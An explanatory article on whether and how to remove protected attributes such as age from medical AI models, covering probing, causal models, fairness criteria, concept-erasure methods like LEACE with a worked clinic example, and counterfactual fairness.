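# Removing protected attributes from AI models when they are causally tied to relevant facts

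## How a model comes to store age, and why removing it is a problem

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as age, sex or race, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Machine-learning models often store such attributes even when their developers never supply them, and a family of fairness methods is designed to remove them. Removal is easy to defend when the attribute is unrelated to the task, but harder when it helps cause what the model predicts, as age helps cause many diseases. Chest X-ray models are the best-studied case.

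Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, trained neural networks on a public collection of chest X-rays. Each network was trained only to detect one finding, which was an effusion (fluid around the lung), an atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) or any abnormality at all. The researchers then froze each network and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to estimate the patient's age. For the effusion network, the estimates were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age for everybody and 6.4 years for a network trained from the start to predict age. The effusion network therefore held some information about age, though much less than the images contain. Its improvement over guessing the mean was roughly a quarter of the improvement achieved by the network trained to predict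 age.

The long first part of such a network turns the image *x* into a list of numbers *z*, called the representation. A short final part, the prediction layer, takes a weighted sum of those numbers to produce a risk score *r*, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the numbers in the representation have no meaning that a person could look up. One common network has 1,024 of them, and none is labelled "heart size" or "age". To learn what they contain, researchers fit a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict an attribute from the representation. A representation encodes an attribute if a probe can predict the attribute from it better than chance. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) use the word in the same way in *Are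 demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*

Later work has found the same thing in models other than Brown and colleagues' networks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, read demographic attributes from disease models for X-rays, skin images and eye images. The finding also holds for current foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used a linear probe to account for more than half of the variation in patients' ages. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, also recovered demographic information with linear probes.

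Withholding the attribute does not stop a model from learning it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this remedy "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other features can stand in for the missing one. Medical images contain such features. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report how well dedicated classifiers separate patients under 60 from older ones, measured by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.92 and 0.93 on two large chest X-ray collections, and about 0.80 and 0.81 on skin and eye images. Sex was hard to tell from eye images (0.64). The amount of information to remove therefore depends on both the kind of image and the attribute.

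### Encoding an attribute and using it

A successful probe shows that the representation contains information about age, but not that the prediction layer uses it. Suppose the representation consists of two independent numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, with the same normal distribution. The disease score is their sum, and their difference, *z*₁ − *z*₂, tracks the patient's age exactly. A probe that computes the difference will read age without error, yet the sum and the difference are statistically independent, so the disease score is unrelated to age. Glocker and colleagues make the same point with coloured shapes, where one combination of two features sorts the colours, another sorts the shapes, and neither task helps with the other. They compare the probe to a diagnostic test that catches every true case but has an unknown rate of false alarms, so a positive result is necessary but not sufficient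 to show that the prediction layer uses the information.

One way to test whether a model uses an attribute is to remove the attribute and see how the predictions change. Kim and colleagues subtracted from each representation everything that a linear regression on the attribute could account for, then retrained the disease classifier on what remained. Sex had been very easy to read from the representations, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered disease AUROC by less than 0.001. Removing age lowered disease AUROC by 0.012, a small but measurable loss, which means that these classifiers used age but hardly used sex. The test covers only linear use. A more flexible probe could still recover sex from the altered representations, so a more flexible disease classifier might have recovered it too.

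Saying that a model "encodes" age can mislead. Petersen and colleagues warn that a representation may contain only signs of disease and still allow a probe to predict age, because the disease is more common among older people. They also show by simulation that one can guess a patient's group from the true diagnoses alone, without an image, and that the guess improves as the number of diagnoses grows. An accurate model's predictions therefore reveal the same information.

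### Age, disease and the image

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. In the graph that matters here, age affects the image both through disease and directly. One arrow runs from age to disease, because ageing raises the risk of many conditions, and another runs from disease to the image, because those conditions leave visible marks. A third runs from age straight to the image, because the chests of healthy old people and healthy young people look different. Brown and colleagues give much the same account and add that age's effects on disease and on the image may run through other factors.

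A structural causal model attaches a rule to each variable in the graph. With *A* for age group, *Y* for true disease status and *X* for the image, the rules are:

- *A* = *U*_A
- *Y* = *f*_Y(*A*, *U*_Y)
- *X* = *f*_X(*Y*, *A*, *U*_X)

The *U* terms stand for everything the graph leaves out, such as a patient's genes or posture in front of the scanner, and the model treats them as independent of one another. Running the rules from top to bottom produces one patient. In an intervention, the analyst overrides the first rule, sets *A* to "younger" for everyone and runs the other two rules again. The result shows how a change of age would affect disease and images across the population. It can differ from the result of comparing the old and young patients in a dataset, who may also differ in how they came to be scanned. In a counterfactual, the analyst keeps one patient's *U* terms and changes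 only *A*, which gives the disease status and image that the same patient would have had at another age. The analyst can also let the change act through one route and hold the other at its original value, which separates the effect that passes through disease from the effect that does not.

The graph helps explain how a model can come to encode age when nobody trained it to. Training favours whatever reduces errors. Signs of disease reduce errors, and they also carry some information about age along the first route. Signs of ageing help when the disease itself is hard to see, because older patients are more likely to be ill. Some encoding may also be incidental, as in the example of the sum and the difference.

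A probe does not distinguish among these, so an intervention that removes everything predictive of age will also remove some signs of disease, as long as disease is itself predictive of age. Brown and colleagues caution that, because breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, a model that must ignore such facts may diagnose less well. They also warn that men do get breast cancer and people with dark skin do get melanoma, and a model that relies on the group instead of the tissue will tend to fail these patients. A cue that a model relies on in place of the evidence it should use is called a shortcut, and an attribute can be one even when it has a real causal link to the disease.

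The fact that a link is real does not mean a model may use it. Jones and Glocker split the image into features caused by the disease and features caused by the attribute, and they call a dataset unbiased if the attribute's features add nothing to the prediction once the disease's features are known. Real datasets break this condition in several ways. In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group. In a presentation disparity, it looks different from group to group. Either can have an innocent or an unjust cause. Prevalence can differ by age because of biology, or by race because of unequal access to health care. Presentation can differ because bodies differ, or because one region refers its patients for scans later than another and so sees more advanced disease. Jones and Glocker hold that an expert in the field has to judge whether each pathway is fair, since the data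 alone are not enough to decide this. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), an earlier version of the same account, concludes that ordinary training is appropriate where the difference is fair, and that developers may sometimes be right to encourage the use of the attribute.

### Group fairness and invariance

Most audits of fairness compare statistics between groups. Write *Ŷ* for the model's yes-or-no prediction, with 1 for yes.

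Demographic parity holds if every group *a* receives positive predictions at the same rate, P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*). Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. And a perfect predictor violates it whenever the true outcome is more common in one group than in another.

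Their own proposal is equalized odds, which requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. In a medical setting, the true-positive rate is the share of sick people the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy people it flags. Formally, P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) must not depend on *a* for *y* = 1 or *y* = 0, a condition that a perfect predictor always meets.

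Calibration by group is a condition on the risk score *R*, not on the final yes-or-no decision. It requires P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = *a*) = *r*, so that in every group, 30% of the people given a risk of 30% have the outcome. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example that white and black defendants with a criminal risk score of 7 should reoffend at comparable rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) states the condition as a count, requiring that within each group, the scores of the people in a risk band add up to the number of them expected to have the outcome. Even a very crude model can be calibrated, since a score that gives everyone the average risk of their group satisfies the condition. Except in special cases, a risk score cannot satisfy both calibration by group and equalized odds.

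Methods that alter a representation usually aim for a stronger condition than equal rates. Marginal invariance means that the representation *Z* has the same distribution in every group. Class-conditional invariance means that this holds among people with the same true outcome. Petersen and colleagues note that each implies one of the criteria above. This is because the model computes its prediction from the representation alone, *Ŷ* = *h*(*Z*), with the same function *h* and the same threshold for everyone. If the representation is independent of group, either overall or given the true outcome, the prediction is too.

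Marginal invariance implies demographic parity:

- P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*h*(*Z*) = 1 | *A* = *a*)
- = P(*h*(*Z*) = 1), because *Z* has the same distribution in every group.

Class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds:

- P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) = P(*h*(*Z*) = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*)
- = P(*h*(*Z*) = 1 | *Y* = *y*), because *Z* has the same distribution in every group once *Y* is fixed.

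Neither implication holds in reverse. A model can give positive predictions at equal rates across age groups even if its representation encodes age, for instance when the prediction layer ignores the part that does. Invariance also requires the whole distribution of risk scores to match between groups (or, if it is class-conditional, between groups among people with the same outcome), while equal rates do not. A representation with class-conditional invariance may still encode age, because it can keep the signs of disease, which are more common among older people.

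### One clinic and five aims

Suppose a clinic has 200 patients, 100 older and 100 younger. The disease affects 40 of the older patients and 10 of the younger ones. Age itself raises the risk. A model has to identify the sick patients from their X-rays.

There are five main answers to the question of what an intervention on such a model should aim for:

1. The model should hold no trace of the attribute, an aim that developers pursue through concept erasure, which alters a representation so that a probe can no longer read the attribute from it.
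2. A person's prediction should be the same had that person belonged to another group, with the causal effects of the change followed through (counterfactual fairness).
3. The intervention should block only the causal pathways that people judge unfair and leave the others open (path-specific fairness).
4. The intervention should remove only the information about the attribute that the true outcome does not explain.
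5. Developers should leave the information in place and judge the model by its decisions and their errors in each group.

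## First view: the model should hold no trace of the attribute

Medical research centres increasingly share representations of images instead of the images themselves, because representations take up less space and spare the recipient much of the computing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) links this practice to the principle of least privilege, under which a shared resource should allow only what its authorised purpose requires. A hospital that releases representations so that others can train detectors for collapsed lungs has no reason to reveal anything else about its patients, and it cannot supervise what recipients do. If the hospital removes age first, no recipient can use the representations to sort patients by age.

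Organisations also reuse representations internally. For example, a hospital that summarises notes with a language model may store the model's internal vectors for search or auditing, and guard them less closely than the notes. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, studied such models and left the field for recorded race out of the input. A linear probe on one of these vectors, an average over the whole input, still picked the correct one of five recorded groups for about 32% of patients, compared with 20% by guessing. Instructing the model to stay neutral about demographics made almost no difference.

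The main argument for removal is that its protection extends to uses nobody foresaw. Under marginal invariance, everything computed from the representation alone is independent of age, whereas an audit of decisions covers only the decisions that somebody thought to audit. Removal also requires little in advance. The developer needs to know the ages of a sample of patients, but doesn't need a causal graph, diagnoses or agreement about which influences of age are fair. People who disagree about the ethics of predicting from age can still agree on how to remove it and how to test whether it is gone.

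### Linear erasure

Complete independence is hard to achieve, but an exact method exists for the weaker goal of preventing any linear probe from predicting the attribute better than a constant guess. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, *b* + *w*·*z*. A representation has linear guardedness if it meets this goal for every convex loss, a family of penalties for wrong predictions that includes squared error and logarithmic loss. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when the representation's mean is the same in every group.

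To see why, take two groups, with *A* = 1 for older patients and *A* = 0 for younger ones. Let *p* be the share of older patients, *m*₁ and *m*₀ the mean representations of the older and younger groups, *m* the overall mean, and *δ* = *m*₁ − *m*₀ the difference between the groups. Equal means imply guardedness:

- By Jensen's inequality, a probe's average convex loss within a group is at least the loss of the group's average prediction.
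- That average prediction is *b* + *w*·*m*₁ for older patients and *b* + *w*·*m*₀ for younger ones.
- If *m*₁ = *m*₀ = *m*, both are the same number, *b* + *w*·*m*. The probe then does no better than somebody who predicts that number for every patient.

For the converse, suppose the means differ. At the best constant guess under the logarithmic loss, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights *w* is −*p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. A small step in the direction of *δ* therefore reduces the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant guess. Since *p*(1 − *p*)*δ* is also the covariance between the representation and the attribute, linear guardedness is equivalent to zero covariance.

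LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal while changing the representation as little as possible. It has three steps, in which Σ stands for the covariance matrix of the representation:

1. Whiten the data. Compute *u* = Σ^(−1/2)(*z* − *m*), which gives numbers that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The difference between the group means becomes *v* = Σ^(−1/2)*δ*.
2. Project out the attribute's direction. Replace *u* with *u*′ = *u* − *v*(*v*·*u*)/(*v*·*v*), which has no component along *v*.
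3. Unwhiten the data. Compute *z*′ = *m* + Σ^(1/2)*u*′, which restores the original scale.

The second step changes the whitened data as little as possible. Whitened data spread equally in all directions, so the average squared size of a linear correction equals the sum of the squared entries of its matrix. The correction must remove *v* completely, and the smallest matrix that does this is the projection onto *v*. Belrose and colleagues show that the resulting map also makes the smallest average squared change in the original coordinates.

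Substituting the first two steps into the third gives a compact formula for two groups:

*z*′ = *z* − *s*(*z*)*δ*, where *s*(*z*) = *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*z* − *m*) / *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*.

The factor *s*(*z*) is in effect an estimate of the patient's age group from the representation, and LEACE moves each patient's representation along *δ* by that amount. LEACE needs recorded ages to fit the formula but not to apply it to a new patient, whereas the regression method that Kim and colleagues used on chest X-ray models needs the recorded age of every patient. But LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit it, and approximate for new patients.

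### A worked example

In the clinic example, 40 of the 100 older patients and 10 of the 100 younger ones are sick. The representation might consist of two numbers, where *z*₁ is 1 if the X-ray shows signs of disease and 0 if it does not, and *z*₂ is 1 for older patients and 0 for younger ones. The signs appear in every sick patient and in no healthy one. The older group's mean is (0.4, 1), the younger group's is (0.1, 0), the overall mean is (0.25, 0.5), and *δ* = (0.3, 1).

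To whiten by hand, start with *z*₂. It has variance 0.25, so *u*₂ = (*z*₂ − 0.5)/0.5. The covariance between the two numbers is 0.075, so each unit of *z*₂ predicts 0.075/0.25 = 0.3 units of *z*₁. Subtracting that prediction leaves *e* = (*z*₁ − 0.25) − 0.3(*z*₂ − 0.5), which is uncorrelated with *z*₂ and has variance 0.165. Dividing by the square root of 0.165 gives *u*₁. (These axes may differ from those of the formula by a rotation, which does not affect the result.)

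In the whitened coordinates, the mean of *u*₁ is 0 in both groups, while the mean of *u*₂ is 1 for older patients and −1 for younger ones. The attribute's direction is therefore the *u*₂ axis, and projecting it out sets *u*₂ to 0 for everyone. Reversing the whitening then gives *z*₂′ = 0.5 and *z*₁′ = *z*₁ − 0.3(*z*₂ − 0.5). This lowers the disease number by 0.15 for every older patient and raises it by 0.15 for every younger one.

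| Patients | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, sick | 40 | (1, 1) | (0.85, 0.5) |
| Older, healthy | 60 | (0, 1) | (−0.15, 0.5) |
| Younger, sick | 10 | (1, 0) | (1.15, 0.5) |
| Younger, healthy | 90 | (0, 0) | (0.15, 0.5) |

Both groups now have the mean (0.25, 0.5), so no linear probe can beat a constant guess.

Earlier methods used an orthogonal projection, which subtracts each patient's own component along *δ*. Here that means subtracting 0.67 times *δ* from sick older patients but 0.39 times *δ* from healthy older ones, because *δ* partly reflects disease as well as age. LEACE subtracts 0.5 times *δ* from both. Its average squared change is 0.273, compared with 0.286 for the orthogonal projection.

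After erasure, a threshold of 0.5 on the first number still separates the sick from the healthy. It flags 40 older patients and 10 younger ones, as before. Linear guardedness makes the average score equal between groups, but not the share of patients above a threshold, so it does not guarantee demographic parity.

Real signs of disease are noisy, so the shift does harm. A sick older patient who was 0.5 above the threshold is now only 0.35 above it, and a healthy younger patient who was 0.5 below it is now only 0.35 below. With equal noise in both groups, the model will miss more disease in older patients and raise more false alarms in younger ones. He and colleagues illustrate the same effect in two dimensions. After LEACE, the only positive and negative cases that overlap are positives from the group where they are more common and negatives from the other group.

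### Nonlinear probes

Two groups can have the same mean and still differ in the rest of their distributions. In the table above, a probe can identify every older patient by checking whether the first number is −0.15 or 0.85, which a small neural network can do but a linear probe cannot.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much of a concept survives erasure in practice, using 13 language models and three concepts (a person's gender, sycophancy and the safety of a response). After LEACE, a small neural network still predicted the concept about 18 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common answer would.

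Researchers had tried to close this gap before. One early linear method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction it uses from the representation, and repeats until new linear classifiers fail. Nonlinear probes can still succeed afterwards. Adversarial training trains one network to predict the attribute and another to produce a representation that prevents the first from doing so, but a new probe may still recover the attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested several earlier methods with a range of nonlinear probes on three text datasets. Even after the best of those methods, the probes could predict the attribute at 8 to 14 points above chance.

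Newer methods try to match the whole distribution between groups, and they differ mainly in how they protect everything else. LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, searches for a set of directions in which the groups look alike and discards the others. It compares the groups through a similarity function *k*, which is close to 1 for two nearby representations and close to 0 for two distant ones:

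distance² = average *k* within group 1 + average *k* within group 0 − 2 × average *k* between the groups.

Saillenfest and Lemberger chose a function that makes this distance zero only if the two distributions are identical. The method works best if LEACE has already made the means equal. The developer decides how many directions to keep, and so how much information to give up for stronger erasure.

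Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, changes the representation gradually. In each round, a network reduces a measure of statistical dependence on the attribute while preserving dependence on the original representation and, if the developer has them, on the task's labels. A second step then rearranges the remaining information so that the next round can preserve it more easily. Since every round produces a usable representation, the researchers can plot how much accuracy falls as they erase more of the attribute.

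Avitan and colleagues assume that real representations fill only a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold, and that an edit which leaves this region damages other information. Their strongest variant, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and corrects the largest differences in spread between the groups. It then trains a nonlinear probe and finds the change to each representation that would affect the probe most. It keeps only the part of that change that follows the directions in which neighbouring real representations vary, takes a small step, and repeats the process. The researchers allowed the method to lose at most three points of accuracy on a second concept it was meant to preserve. It stayed within that limit in 37 of 39 cases, and in those cases it brought the nonlinear probe to chance on average. Steps of similar size without the manifold constraint left the probe about 10 points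 above chance.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) uses a conditional autoencoder. An encoder turns the representation into a new one, and a decoder rebuilds the original from the new one and the person's true attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the encoder can drop it without making the reconstruction worse. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any dependence between the new representation and the attribute.

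*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) defines perfect erasure as giving representations the same distribution in every group without losing other information. The method applies a separate reversible map to each group so that all groups end up with roughly the same bell-shaped distribution. To choose the map, it must predict each person's group from the representation, and wrong predictions leave some errors.

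Several of these studies used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short online biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. The task is to remove gender from the representations in BERT, an older language model, and still predict the profession. A guess of the more common gender is right about 54% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession | Measured by |
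|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 of 768 directions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |
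| MUtE | near chance | 70.2% | Saillenfest |

The studies used different probes and different versions of the data, so small differences between rows from different studies mean little. The conditional autoencoder's lead over Obliviator is more reliable because it comes from a single study that used the same probes for both. Methods have improved quickly, and some of the accuracy loss under older methods was clearly due to flaws in those methods.

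The loss of accuracy also depends on the kind of model. When Akbari and colleagues applied Obliviator with profession labels to DeepSeek, a larger language model, accuracy at predicting profession fell only slightly. They infer that the loss may reflect how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and not necessarily a link between the two in the world. This is good evidence that removing gender need not reduce accuracy as much as it did with BERT. Some loss may still be unavoidable, because some professions in the data have more women than others.

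Other results suggest that real associations make erasure harder. Avitan and colleagues also removed each of 40 attributes, such as "male", from representations of celebrity photographs, and checked the damage to five other attributes. Allowing at most one point of lost accuracy, MANCE++ found an acceptable edit for 39 of the 40 when the other five were the least correlated with the removed attribute, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated, as lipstick is with "male". Akbari and colleagues varied the correlation between race (inferred from dialect) and sentiment in a set of tweets, and found that erasure did more damage when the correlation was stronger. They attribute this to biased sampling, but a true association in the population would have the same effect on an eraser.

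Protection against misuse also depends on whether someone can undo the edit. Simai and colleagues tested this on toxicity with a reversible edit called MiMiC. A new probe detected toxicity with 71% accuracy after the edit and 85% after they inverted it, close to the 87% for untouched representations. LEACE, LEOPARD and the conditional autoencoder discard information, so a recipient cannot simply invert them.

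Age poses a further difficulty because LEOPARD, MUtE and the conditional autoencoder all require an attribute with separate categories, so a developer would have to divide age into bands. Even if the band "over 60" were perfectly erased, a representation could still distinguish patients of 61 from patients of 85, as long as it did not reveal which patients were over 60.

### The assumption of independence

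Simai and colleagues prove that their method can remove an attribute and keep everything else, and they state openly what the proof assumes. In their set-up, the attribute *A* and a second factor *U*, which stands for everything worth keeping, together determine the original representation *z*, and no two combinations of *A* and *U* give the same *z*. They assume that *U* is independent of *A*. Now suppose that the new representation *z*′ is independent of *A* and that the decoder can rebuild *z* perfectly from *z*′ and *A*. Writing *H* for uncertainty (entropy) and *I* for shared information, the argument runs:

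- *I*(*z*; *z*′) = *H*(*z* | *A*) − *H*(*z* | *z*′, *A*), because *z*′ is independent of *A*.
- *H*(*z* | *z*′, *A*) = 0, because the decoder makes no errors.
- *H*(*z* | *A*) = *H*(*U* | *A*), because *z* and *U* determine each other once *A* is known.
- *H*(*U* | *A*) = *H*(*U*), because *U* is independent of *A*.

So *z*′ keeps all the information in *U*. Only the last line depends on the assumption. Without it, *H*(*U* | *A*) is smaller than *H*(*U*) by exactly the information that the content worth keeping carries about the attribute.

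The assumption may be roughly true for gender and the topic of an essay, but it is false for age and disease, because a diagnostic model must keep information about disease, and age is one of the causes of disease. If *z*′ revealed disease status without error, it would indicate disease more often in the clinic's older patients than in its younger ones, so no improvement in the method could also make *z*′ independent of age.

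An eraser can keep a patient's position relative to others in the same age group. Suppose the original representation ranks patients by how strongly their X-rays suggest disease. An eraser could replace this rank with the patient's rank within the age group, which has the same distribution in both groups. MUtE does something similar, one direction at a time. The top 10% of each group are sick and the bottom 60% are healthy. The remaining patients are 30 older people who are all sick and 30 younger people who are all healthy, and a model that sees only the new rank cannot tell these two sets apart. Theorems set a lower bound on the resulting errors in the general case.

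In the same example, someone who has both the new ranks and the diagnoses can work out the age group of all 60 patients in the middle, because the sick ones are older and the healthy ones younger. The guarantee that nobody can recover age therefore covers only the representation by itself, and recipients of medical data often have other records.

Simai and colleagues used simulations to test what happens as the assumption gradually fails. They generated data from three hidden numbers, made the attribute depend on the first, and varied the strength of that dependence from none to complete. The method kept prediction of the attribute at chance throughout, and the two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The related number became harder to recover as the dependence grew, though most of it survived up to a strength of about one half. The researchers regard this loss as mild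 and well contained, which is reasonable for a general-purpose representation but less so for a diagnostic model, where the related number would represent the disease.

Linear erasure runs into the same conflict, as He and colleagues prove. Suppose a linear score averages *n*₁ for the sick and *n*₀ for the healthy, regardless of age. In the clinic, the older group's average is then 0.4*n*₁ + 0.6*n*₀ and the younger group's is 0.1*n*₁ + 0.9*n*₀, a difference of 0.3(*n*₁ − *n*₀). Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so *n*₁ = *n*₀ and the score no longer separates the sick from the healthy on average. A linearly guarded score can separate them only if its average differs between older and younger patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE creates such a difference in the worked example by moving the two age groups' scores 0.15 in opposite directions.

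Liu and colleagues found a related problem when they used adversarial training on hospital notes to remove recorded race from one vector, the model's state at the last word of its input. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 20.3% on that vector, practically chance, but stayed at about 32% on the vector averaged over the whole input. A classifier that read only the model's finished summaries identified the right group for 29.9% of patients, compared with 29.8% when it read summaries written by clinicians. Much of what the classifier detected may therefore come from facts that an ordinary summary contains, and removing race from every vector inside the model would not remove it from those facts.

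This weakens the argument from least privilege. If the authorised purpose is to diagnose disease, the recipient is entitled to the diagnosis, and He and colleagues calculate how much that alone reveals about age. When a yes-or-no diagnosis is the only clue, the best AUROC for guessing the group is one half plus half the difference in disease rates, which for the clinic is 0.5 + 0.3/2 = 0.65. A representation that supports perfect diagnosis must reveal at least this much, so removing every trace of the attribute goes further than least privilege requires. He and colleagues therefore aim to remove only what the representation reveals about the attribute beyond the diagnosis. They propose a version of LEACE that works within each diagnosis. A related method, SPLINCE, preserves the representation's covariance with the diagnosis.

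## Second view: the prediction should be the same had the person belonged to another group

A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed this criterion, which concerns only the traces of an attribute that the attribute itself caused, whereas erasure treats all traces alike. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the moral intuition behind it, that people should not fare differently because of factors outside their control, such as where they were born or what race others take them to be. American courts sometimes reason similarly, asking whether an employer would have dismissed somebody but for that person's sex. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis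 and Veitch, 2023) cites this test as legal support for the criterion.

Let *A* be the attribute, *X* everything else the model observes about a person and *U*, as before, the background factors. A predictor *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if, for every *x* and *y* and every pair of groups *a* and *a*′,

P(*Ŷ*_{A←a}(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*_{A←a′}(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*).

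The left side describes the prediction for the person as they are. The right side describes the prediction for the same person if their group were different, including everything that difference would affect. Both sides condition on the same facts because both concern the same person.

A weaker rule would require only that the overall rate of positive predictions be the same if everyone belonged to one group as if everyone belonged to the other. Loftus and colleagues show that a predictor could satisfy this rule and still reverse every individual's prediction when that person's race changed, as long as half the predictions changed from positive to negative and half from negative to positive.

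### Computing a counterfactual

Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. In a simplified version, *A* is 1 for members of this group and 0 for everybody else, *U* is aggressiveness, and the preference for red cars is *X* = *A* + *U*. For a member of the group with *X* = 3, the computation has three steps:

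1. Infer the background factors. Since *X* = 3 and *A* = 1, *U* must be 2.
2. Change the attribute. Set *A* to 0 and leave *U* alone.
3. Recompute everything the attribute affects. *X* becomes 0 + 2 = 2.

A premium that depends on *X* alone would fall if the driver's race were changed, so it is unfair even if the insurer never asks about race. A premium that depends on *X* − *A* would stay at 2. The insurer therefore needs to use the driver's race, rather than withhold it, to cancel its effect. In this example the fair premium is also the most accurate, because race has no effect on accidents.

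Real data rarely determine *U* exactly, and the first step then yields a range of possible values with a probability for each.

Kusner and colleagues also prove that a predictor is fair if it uses no descendants of the protected attribute, meaning anything the attribute causes directly or through other variables. Changing the attribute would leave all of that predictor's inputs the same. Few observed facts about people are non-descendants, so developers usually have to infer hidden ones. For example, an X-ray is a descendant of age, so a fair diagnostic model could use it only as evidence about background factors.

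### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex affect all three, so a fair predictor could not use the exam scores or earlier grades directly. They built two predictors. For "Fair K", they assumed that a student's knowledge, which is not observed, raises exam scores and grades and is independent of race and sex. The predictor infers each student's knowledge and uses only that. "Fair Add" estimates how race and sex shift exam scores and earlier grades, subtracts those shifts and predicts from the remainders.

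Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, reran the comparison and added two simple methods that convert each student's standing within a group into the same standing in the whole population. The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better).

| Predictor | Kusner and colleagues | Rosenblatt and Witter |
|---|---|---|
| All data, including race and sex | 0.873 | 0.881 |
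| All data except race and sex | 0.894 | 0.933 |
| Fair K | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Fair Add | 0.918 | 0.908 |
| Conversion of standing within the group | not tested | 0.919 and 0.921 |

In the original experiment, the two fair predictors had errors 5% and 6% larger than the unrestricted model's. The researchers measured these errors against first-year grades, which they consider biased, so part of the increase is intended.

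Kusner and colleagues checked the two ordinary predictors for fairness by using the hidden-knowledge model to simulate students, first with their recorded race and sex and then with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions, but changing sex hardly did, because sex had little effect on scores in the fitted model. This check can show that a predictor is unfair if grades arise the way the causal model describes, but it doesn't test whether they do.

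### The clinic

Suppose each of the clinic's 200 patients has a hidden susceptibility *U*, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both age groups. An older patient is sick if *U* is below 0.4, and a younger patient is sick if *U* is below 0.1.

| Susceptibility | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 10 sick | 10 sick |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 30 sick | 30 healthy |
| Above 0.4 | 60 healthy | 60 healthy |

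If an older patient is sick, *U* is between 0 and 0.4. Had the same patient been in the younger group, they would be sick only if *U* were below 0.1, which has a probability of one quarter. So 10 of the 40 sick older patients would still be sick if they were young, and the other 30 would be healthy.

A counterfactually fair model must treat everyone in a row of the table alike, because changing a patient's age moves them only within their row. The middle row contains the same 60 patients that an eraser can't tell apart if it keeps only each patient's rank within an age group. The model either flags them all and raises 30 false alarms among the young, or flags none and misses 30 of the 50 sick patients. A model that reported the signs of disease would make no errors.

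The result is worse if the model's only inputs are the patient's age and whether signs of disease are present. A patient at 0.05 is sick at either age, so sick older and sick younger patients must get the same prediction. A patient at 0.2 is sick if old and healthy if young, so healthy younger patients must get that prediction too. A patient at 0.5 is healthy at either age, so healthy older patients must get the same prediction as healthy younger ones. The only model that is fair on this view therefore gives everybody the same prediction.

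Kusner and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by averaging over the values that *U* might have. Trained with squared error, it would assign a risk of 1 to the top row, 0.5 to the middle row (where half the patients are sick) and 0 to the bottom row. A sick older patient has a one-quarter chance of being in the top row and a three-quarters chance of being in the middle one, so their score would be 0.625. A healthy younger patient would score about 0.17. These scores separate the sick from the healthy, but they no longer strictly meet the definition, since a patient whose *U* is 0.2 would score 0.625 if old and 0.17 if young.

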